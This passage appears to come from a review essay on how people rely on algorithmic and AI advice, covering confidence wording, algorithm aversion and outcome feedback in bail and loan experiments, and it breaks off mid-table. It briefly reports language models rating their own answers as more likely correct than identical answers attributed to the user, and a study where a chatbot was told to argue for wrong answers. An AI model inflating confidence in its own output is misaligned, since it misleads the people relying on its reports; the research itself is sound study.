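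When the scores were reversed, learners reached an average *w* of −2.15 and non-learners 0.01. The non-learners had therefore stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but never learned that it meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. When the AI was wrong, learners changed *w* about thirty times as fast as non-learners did.

Li and Steyvers also found that people shown overconfident scores changed *w* faster after correct predictions (a rate of 0.55) than after wrong ones (0.05). They interpret this as people learning most from the most informative outcomes. But wrong predictions in this group had scores of around 50%, where logit(*c*) is near zero and *w* barely changes whatever the rate. The data therefore contain little information about the rate after wrong predictions. Overall, the model matched 75% of people's individual judgments.

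The experiment shows that people can learn what a distorted score means when they have nothing else to think about. A judge or doctor also has her own evidence, which could help her spot a misleading score or distract her from its pattern. She would also see far fewer mistakes, since a model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three in fifty cases, compared with 25 in this experiment. Even in this simple task, people shown overconfident scores were right only 55% of the time over the first ten trials, which may explain why ten practice photographs helped so little in Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment.

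### Confidence in words

A chatbot usually gives no score, so people have to judge its confidence from its wording. Small changes in phrasing can have large effects. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
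| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 responses per phrase. If so, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between doubt and certainty.

These phrases would be useful if they reflected how likely the model was to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some also answered the questions themselves.

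The researchers measured how often a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about their likely mistakes. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

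Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that advisers persuaded people of false claims as effectively as true ones when those people lacked confidence in the true answer, or saw only fixed hints instead of having a conversation.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with one of three levels of certainty: not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants saw each version regardless of the model's internal confidence, and the researchers then selected the cases where the wording matched that confidence. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. Nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the benefit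 might be larger once people learned they could rely on the wording.

However, better estimates did not make participants' answers more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could sometimes tell that the model's answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to choose a better one.

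People who can look things up are in a better position. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For some of these people, half the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the doubt was no guide to which were wrong.

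| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI, never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person doubt, answers without it | 92% | 44% |
| First-person doubt, answers with it | 89% | 52% |
| General doubt, answers without it | 95% | 33% |
| General doubt, answers with it | 83% | 48% |

People who saw first-person doubt in some of the AI's answers got 73% of all questions right, compared with 64% for those who never saw any doubt. Agreeing with the AI less often at random would not have helped, because the AI was right exactly half the time. The hedges probably worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also did better than people who never saw any doubt on wrong answers that carried no hedge, so occasional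 doubt may have made them more careful throughout. However, the breakdown in the table is exploratory, and the gain from general doubt could be due to chance.

A misleading hedge can thus improve decisions if it leads people to check a better source. It is much less useful to people who can't check. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. People who saw it were still no more accurate than people without the AI, who got 74% right, though the test was harsh because the AI was wrong half the time.

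The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the start of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time when it used such wording in English and 15% to 16% of the time in the other three languages.

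Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer, which gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate assumes that people follow confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong, and it combines results from different sets of questions. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but readers of Japanese discounted the hedges, so the extra hedging did not protect them from relying on wrong answers.

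Newer language models still give misleading confidence estimates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the confidence that models state when asked, two models outperformed a human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's, largely regardless of whether the answers were correct. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. Users may therefore get a more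 cautious estimate of a chatbot's answer if they present the answer as their own.

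## Do people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes?

People who are free to ignore a model may stop using it altogether after seeing it make mistakes. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students used an automated aid to help them judge whether photographic slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first, they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

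Dzindolet and colleagues argued in 2002 that people tend to expect automated systems to be perfect, which would make any error a shock. Explaining why errors happen may soften that shock, but it could also make people rely more on a system they should distrust, because the explanation contains no information about how often the system is wrong.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a model that predicts better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested for it in five experiments with 2,367 people.

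In three of the experiments, participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each real student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates, which combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. In the other two experiments, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using facts such as each state's population rank and number of major airports. For both tasks, the researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts.

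Most of the experiments divided participants into four groups. One group made practice forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the whole of the next round. In the first experiment, that round covered ten students, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. In the airline experiments, it covered a single state. A perfect forecast earned a dollar, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

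An online course page, *Reproducing the original findings*, reanalyses the data from the largest experiment, in which 1,036 people ranked states:

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of people who had. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Seeing their own errors had no detectable effect on people's choices, although these errors were almost twice as large as the model's (8.3 ranks on average, compared with 4.4).

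Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model make smaller errors on average. In the largest experiment, 230 of 255 did. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply that 103 of those 230 (45%) then chose the model, a smaller share than among people who had never seen it perform. In a smaller version of the same experiment, the corresponding drop could have been due to chance.

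"Abandon" overstates these results. Many people bet on their own forecasts rather than the model's without having seen any errors, and seeing the model perform changed the choice of only about one person in seven. The effect was larger in the first business-school experiment, where the test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model, compared with 0.15 in the large airline experiment.

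### When is it a mistake to leave?

It can be sensible to lose confidence in a model after seeing its errors. In the large airline experiment, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to get about 30 right, while those who had seen it perform came closer, expecting about 15.

Leaving the model is a mistake only if the alternative is worse. People in this experiment who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average and that they were off by 8.3, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. The estimates are group averages, so some people may have thought they were better than the model. But among those who expected the model to make perfect forecasts more often than they would, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

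Across all five experiments, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. Most people apparently chose the model only if it seemed clearly better.

The business-school experiments are weaker evidence that abandoning the model is a mistake. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles and people's by about 27. Answering "50" for every student would be off by about 25, if the students' ranks were evenly spread. The model was only slightly better than that constant guess, which could explain why seeing it perform made so many people less willing to use it. In the first of these experiments, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. The other 29 had some evidence, from 15 students, that they could forecast at least as well as the model. Betting on the human would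 also have earned participants only 40 cents less on average ($1.38, compared with $1.78 for the model).

People might keep relying on their own judgment because they expect it to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. But in the experiment where everyone practised on 15 students, participants' average error barely changed, from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards.

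Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another explanation in 2020, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarizes. They argue that people will risk very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, so they prefer human forecasts, which vary more in quality. This is because people have *diminishing sensitivity* to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 5 feels larger than the difference between being off by 20 and by 25.

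Suppose people's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size. A model that is always off by 9 then causes a displeasure of 3. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but causes an average displeasure of only 2.2. Someone who reacts this way would prefer the person, even though the model is more accurate on average.

This account doesn't fit the large airline experiment well, because people expected the model to be perfect more often than they were themselves. It may work better for outcomes that are hard to predict, where a cautious model rarely gets very close. It also makes it harder to say when rejecting the model is a mistake, because if only a near-perfect forecast is useful, it can be rational to choose the method that produces more of them, even if its average error is larger. But Dietvorst and colleagues'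 participants would have earned more by using the model under their payment rules.

### A small amount of control

People who doubt a model may keep using it if they can correct it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told participants that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then had them choose between their own forecasts and the model's before they made any forecasts.

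In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could overrule half of the forecasts by any amount. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment to each forecast | Chose the model |
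|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. People who chose the model moved its forecasts by less than they were allowed, on average by 1.3 percentiles with a limit of 2 and by 5 with a limit of 10.

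These people chose before they had used the model. A third experiment tested whether 818 other people would stay with the model after using it. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error, and then picked a method for ten more. In each group, only 11% to 19% chose to rely entirely on themselves, and the rest used the model in some way. Most chose to combine its forecasts with their own judgment, an option that participants in the 2015 experiments did not have. Part of the earlier aversion may therefore have come from having to choose between the model and their own judgment.

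Letting people adjust the forecasts in the first round also made them more willing to use the model unchanged in the second. Of those people, 30% chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept the model unchanged in the first round. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that another possible reason for the difference is that people who had been forced to accept the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

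| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Small adjustments did not detectably improve on the model, and unrestricted adjustments made the forecasts worse. People chose their own methods, so these results may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, the results suggest that people did not know which forecasts needed correcting. The benefit of allowing adjustments was that people relied on the model more overall.

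People can become more willing to use a model without forecasting any better. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had 1,040 people rank states by airline passengers. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 77% of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Yet the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, because those who chose the model often made large changes to its forecasts and those who rejected it forecast especially badly.

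Control also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In another experiment, people chose whether to use the forecasts of a past participant or of an algorithm instead of their own. Letting them adjust those forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the past participant's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People seem to want a say in any forecast they know is imperfect, and in this experiment they chose the algorithm's forecasts more often than another person's.

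### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied this preference in three experiments. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Everyone in an experiment saw the same advice, the average of earlier participants' answers, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice (weight of advice), from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

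| Task | Participants | Weight if "from people" | Weight if "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess someone's body weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm in all three tasks, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the romantic attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give less weight to the algorithm.

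Logg and colleagues' results are compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 results, because Logg and colleagues' participants never learned whether the advice was right. The participants in the 2015 studies also either preferred the model or were about evenly split before they had seen it perform.

The two sets of experiments also differ in what people could choose instead of the model. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People's confidence in the model was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but they were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53). Much of the apparent distrust of models may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment.

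However, self-confidence can't fully explain the effect of seeing errors. In the last of the 2015 experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. They were more willing to choose the model than participants in the first experiment, who chose between the model's forecasts and their own, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

People who show algorithm appreciation may still rely on algorithms too little. In another experiment, 671 people received either an estimate from one randomly chosen person or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's answers. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight close to 1. They actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm than on the person but fell further short of the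 best weight for it.

Professionals may rely on algorithms less than laypeople do. Logg and colleagues compared 301 laypeople with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and when it came from an algorithm their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. One experiment with a small group of professionals can't establish how judges or doctors would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that they accept algorithmic advice as readily as laypeople do.

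### One failure against many successes

Yu and colleagues (2017) found that a system's failures affect people's trust more than its successes do. This may sound like a bias, but some asymmetry is reasonable for any model that is usually right. Suppose a reviewer believes that a model is right with probability *p*, and gives that belief as much weight as a record of *m* cases. After one more case, her estimate should change as follows:

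- after a success, it rises by (1 − *p*) ÷ (*m* + 1)
- after a failure, it falls by *p* ÷ (*m* + 1)

If *p* is 90% and *m* is 20, a success raises her estimate by about 0.5 percentage points and a failure lowers it by about 4.3, nine times as much. If the model is right 90% of the time, it will average nine successes per failure, and her estimate will stay about the same. She overreacts to failures only if her trust declines even though the model performs as well as she expected. Researchers therefore need to know what people expected before they can call a drop in trust irrational.

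A fall in trust might be temporary, but participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments chose only once whether to use the model, so the results don't establish whether those who rejected it would have returned to it later. In practice, a reviewer who stops consulting a model also stops seeing its successes, so she has little chance to discover that stopping was a mistake. In the betting game, people kept seeing the AI system's answers after its confident mistakes, and their judgments largely recovered, though their bets stayed low.

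How people learn about a model's errors may also affect whether they keep using it. In the speed-dating experiment, reliance rose after people saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) reports that guidance showing the accuracy of both kinds of forecast can remove the effects of feedback on people's choices between them. In the 2015 experiments, people who saw both sets of forecasts had to work out the comparison from 10 or 15 separate pairs of errors. Perhaps they remembered the model's largest errors better than its average error. An organization that wants reviewers to keep using a better model could show them its average error next to their own, though no experiment here compares that summary with the same results shown case by case.

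### Errors on easy tasks

Some AI systems fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than failures on hard tasks do. The study involved 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

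Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They wrote the instructions themselves and earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

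The table compares the average bids with what the chance would be worth if the tool succeeded as often on the new diagrams as on the first ten.

| Errors in the first ten diagrams | Average bid | Value at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | 45¢ |
| 3 | 24¢ | 35¢ |
| 5 | 21¢ | 25¢ |

Bids fell by only 6 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People had good reason to lower their bids by less than the drop in value, because ten diagrams are a small sample. Someone who gave her earlier beliefs about such tools as much weight as 23 diagrams would have lowered her bid by about 6 cents. Participants also had to write the instructions, so their own mistakes could make the tool fail. That may be one reason even the highest average bid was only 27 cents. The results show no sign that people overreacted to additional errors. The experiment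 can't measure algorithm aversion, because the alternative to the tool was keeping the money, not relying on a human who did worse.

Bids differed little depending on whether the tool made errors on easy or hard diagrams. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two earlier studies cited by Anthis and colleagues had found that people judged a model to be less accurate if it failed on easy tasks. The new experiment found a weak sign of the same effect in a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, where scores changed slightly less favourably after errors on easy diagrams. As with the confident models in the speed-dating experiment, a difference in people's beliefs did not lead to a clear difference in their behaviour.

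Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI may be an exception. In this group, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. People who follow news about AI may already know that such tools can fail at simple things, and so learn less from seeing it happen.

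## What changes when people learn the outcome after every case?

A reviewer who learns the outcome of every case can compare it with the model's prediction and her own, which should help her judge how accurate both are. She also learns how common the outcome is, for instance how many released defendants return for their trial. That alone may improve her predictions, even if she has learned nothing about when to rely on the model.

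### Defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen tested outcome feedback as one of six conditions. In their pretrial task, 1,156 people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release. In their loan task, 732 people estimated the risk that a borrower would default, using facts such as income, credit score and the size of the loan. Each person judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

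The pretrial model has about a two in three chance of scoring a defendant who broke the terms above one who complied. This probability is called the model's *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In tests, the pretrial model averaged 0.66 and the loan model 0.71.

One group worked without a model, and a second saw the model's score with each case. The other four groups also saw the score, each with one change. One group's answer form was preset to the model's score, another group had to answer before seeing the score, and a third got an explanation of the score. The last group learned after each answer what the defendant or borrower had done.

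Green and Chen graded every estimate with the *Brier score*, in the version where higher is better:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if they don't. Participants earned up to five cents per case in proportion to this score. The last row of the table shows what someone would have scored by answering 30% every time.

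| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who saw the score, then each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| People who answered first, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Always answering 30% | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Feedback made people less accurate in both tasks. With defendants, people who saw only the score closed 46% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model, while those who also saw outcomes closed 1%. With borrowers, the figures were 68% and 33%. The prefilled form and the explanations made no detectable difference.

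The harm from feedback began early. In the feedback group, 42.9% of people gave exactly the model's estimate for the first defendant, but an average of 26.4% did for the other 39. Answers also moved towards the ends of the scale. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first defendant and 2.8 times as common after the first borrower. Green and Chen think people started to treat the estimate as a yes-or-no guess because every outcome they saw was a yes or a no.

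It is easy to see why someone might drift that way. Suppose a defendant's risk really is 30%:

| | Chance | Score for answering 30% | Score for answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant complies | 70% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Defendant breaks the terms | 30% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.70 |

If an event happens in three cases out of ten, a forecast of 0% looks better in hindsight than a forecast of 30% in the other seven, although it scores worse on average. Someone who learns from one outcome at a time will therefore usually see a reason to make more extreme forecasts.

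Feedback also widened a racial gap in how people's estimates differed from the model's. People who saw outcomes gave estimates that averaged 1.3 percentage points above the model's for Black defendants and 2.8 points below for white defendants, a gap of 4.1 points. Among people who saw only the score, the gap was 2.3 points. In the sample, 40% of Black defendants and 21% of white defendants had broken the terms of release. People may have noticed this difference in the outcomes and adjusted for it, although the scores already reflected part of it through facts such as earlier arrests.

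### Could people judge the model?

After the task, participants rated the model's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions. Each had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the model was more accurate for some participants than for others. Even with feedback, their ratings did not track the model's actual accuracy, and their confidence did not track their own performance. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) had earlier found that 554 people who never saw outcomes could not accurately judge the model's performance or their own.

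People with feedback also did not rely more on the model's better predictions. For defendants, they gave the model's estimate slightly less weight when it turned out to be closer to the truth. For borrowers, there was no detectable relationship between the estimate's accuracy and the weight people gave it.

These two tests are harsh, though. Everyone who did the same task used the same model, so its record varied between participants only by chance. If all 40 estimates were 30% and all were well founded, the model's average score would still typically vary by about 0.03 from one participant to the next. A sensible participant would mostly ignore such differences. Whether a 30% estimate scores 0.91 or 0.51 also depends on what the defendant does later, which nobody knows when deciding how much to rely on the estimate. The fall in accuracy is better evidence against feedback than people failing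 these tests.

### One outcome and a 30% estimate

How much *should* one outcome change a reviewer's opinion of the model? Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the model's 30% scores are accurate and that half the defendants with this score actually break the terms. After each outcome, she should update the odds:

new odds that 30% is accurate = old odds × Pr(outcome if the risk is 30%) ÷ Pr(outcome if the risk is 50%)

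Her belief that the score is accurate should fall from 50% to 38% if the defendant breaks the terms (a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.5) and rise to 58% if the defendant complies (0.7 ÷ 0.5). She would need about 35 outcomes, all for defendants scored 30%, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Participants saw 40 defendants in total, with many different scores. A fall in agreement from 43% to 26% straight after the first outcome therefore can't have come from sound evidence about the model.

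Discovering that the model is better than oneself is almost as hard. Suppose the reviewer puts the risk that a defendant won't comply at 50%, and the model correctly puts it at 30%. Her answer scores 0.75 whatever happens. The model scores higher than that unless the defendant doesn't comply, which happens three times out of ten. After 40 cases like this, there is still a 12% chance that the model's total score is no higher than hers.

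People can learn more from a calibrated estimate than from an outcome, because the estimate draws on thousands of earlier outcomes. The group that answered before seeing the model's estimate gave its first answers without help, but they still scored 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for borrowers, well above the answers of people who never saw a model. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the model's estimates for earlier cases had trained this group. Its first answers also scored higher than those of people who saw the model's estimate while answering and learned every outcome (0.751 and 0.779).

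### Right or wrong on bail

A yes-or-no prediction should be easier to check than a percentage. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants answered, saw a program's prediction, and answered again. They read that the program was right 68% of the time.

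In the first study, 103 people did this without feedback. Their first answers differed from the program's in 1,458 cases, and they switched to its answer in 340 of them, a switch fraction of 23%. Their accuracy barely rose, from 60.2% to 61.6%. Accepting every prediction would have given them 68%.

In the second study, 20 new people judged the same defendants and learned after each final answer whether the defendant had reoffended. They made nearly the same predictions as the first group and were not detectably more likely to change their answer after seeing the program's prediction.

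Four more groups of 20 also received feedback, but each saw the cases in a different order. One group saw mostly correct predictions first, and another saw mostly incorrect ones. A third began mainly with predictions that defendants would reoffend, and the fourth mainly with predictions that they would not. The order had no detectable effect on how people used the program.

The second study had only 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect of feedback. In the first study, people changed their answer in 7.6% of cases. A third study, with groups of the same size, estimated differences from that rate with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The second study would therefore probably not have detected an increase to 10%. It could have detected an effect as large as that of paying people to agree with the program, which raised the rate by six to eight points in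 the third study. The people with and without feedback also took part in separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

This feedback gave people little reason to follow the program more, however well they learned from it. They disagreed with the program in about 14 of the 50 cases. Their accuracy and the program's imply that the program was right in roughly nine of these and they were right in five. If each had been equally likely to be right, the program would still have been right in nine or more of the 14 about one time in five.

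The halfway summaries in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment gave people much clearer evidence than the case-by-case outcomes in the bail task. The model had beaten nearly everyone, often by a wide margin, and each participant saw their own total next to the model's. In the bail task, the difference was smaller and people had to keep count themselves.

The stronger intervention in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's later test of court warnings reduced reliance, but it combined feedback with other measures, so feedback alone may not have caused the reduction.

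### Learning how common reoffending is

Feedback improved people's predictions in an experiment where they had no model to rely on. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people to read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, close to the 65% for COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case. But after each prediction, participants learned whether they were right and saw their running score, feedback that judges hardly ever get.

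In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 645 people and gave no feedback to a randomly chosen group of them. They also added three sets of cases in which reoffending was less common. The table compares the original task with one in which people predicted arrests for violent crime.

| Share correct | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
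|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| New arrest for a violent crime (11% of defendants) | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The figures for people with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

A gain of 23 percentage points on violent crime looks like a great success for feedback. But people could have achieved all of it without getting any better at telling defendants apart. Someone who picks a share *r* of defendants at random, and predicts that they will be arrested for a violent crime, is right this often:

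accuracy = 0.11 × *r* + 0.89 × (1 − *r*)

This gives an accuracy of 60% when *r* is 37%, and 83% when *r* is 8%. Predicting violence less often would therefore be enough to raise accuracy that much. Predicting that nobody will be arrested for violence is 89% accurate, which is better than the people with feedback and the same as COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues found that people with feedback became less likely to predict reoffending. All participants had read several times how common reoffending was, but only those who saw the outcomes made much use of this information. People often neglect such *base rates* when they read them as a number, and take more notice when they experience them case by case.

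The original task is a better test of whether feedback helps people judge individual defendants. Because about half of the defendants were arrested again, someone guessing at random would score between 48% and 52%, however often they predicted an arrest. To do much better, people had to tell which defendants would be arrested again. Feedback was associated with a gain of only two percentage points on this task, and some of that gain may have come from practice.

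A direct test would compare how well the two groups ranked defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues report rankings only for people without feedback, because people with feedback kept changing their estimates as they learned how common reoffending was. Someone who gives one defendant a 60% chance of reoffending and a later defendant 30% may have lowered her estimate for defendants in general without thinking that the second is safer than the first.

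The same lesson about base rates may help explain why feedback improved predictions here and worsened them in Green and Chen's study. Lin and colleagues also collected percentages, but they counted any answer below 50% as a prediction that the defendant would not reoffend. If someone lowers her estimate from 60% to 0% for defendants whose true risk is 30%, her yes-or-no predictions will be right 70% of the time instead of 30%, but her average Brier score will stay at 0.70. If she had started at 40%, her yes-or-no accuracy would stay the same and her Brier score would worsen from 0.78 to 0.70. Moving estimates towards 0% can therefore raise yes-or-no accuracy while worsening Brier scores.

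### Learning about oneself

Outcome feedback can also affect reliance by showing people when they do badly without help. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with moving dots, students who had practised on hard displays, with the right answer shown after each one, asked for the aid's help on hard displays most often. They had been right only 53% of the time in practice, and the practice did not make them better at hard displays later.

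Some students saw summaries of their own accuracy during the main task, and these had less consistent effects. Among students who had practised on hard displays, those who saw summaries asked for help on 27% of all displays, compared with 21% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, summaries seemed to have the opposite effect. Those who saw them asked for help on 15% of displays, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used their scores to track their improvement and saw less reason to compare themselves with the aid.

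The next experiment showed students the aid's accuracy alongside their own, but they still used the aid far less than they should have on hard displays.

Feedback can even make people less willing to follow a rule that they know is better than their own judgment. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants used three grades from a student's report card to predict whether the student had received honours. They had a simple rule, which was to predict honours for anyone with two or more A's. The rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants read that most people who tried to beat it did worse. Most departed from the rule anyway, and they did so more when they received feedback.

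Only people with feedback saw the rule fail, which it did in about three cases out of ten. They may have thought they could have predicted those failures and tried to spot the next one. Unless something in the grades shows when the rule will fail, people who depart from it are more likely to replace a right answer than a wrong one.

### A chatbot that is always right or always wrong

Feedback has a much larger effect in Jones and colleagues' 2026 experiments with a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, one at a time, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong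 answer every time with others.

On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Right answer shown after each question? | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
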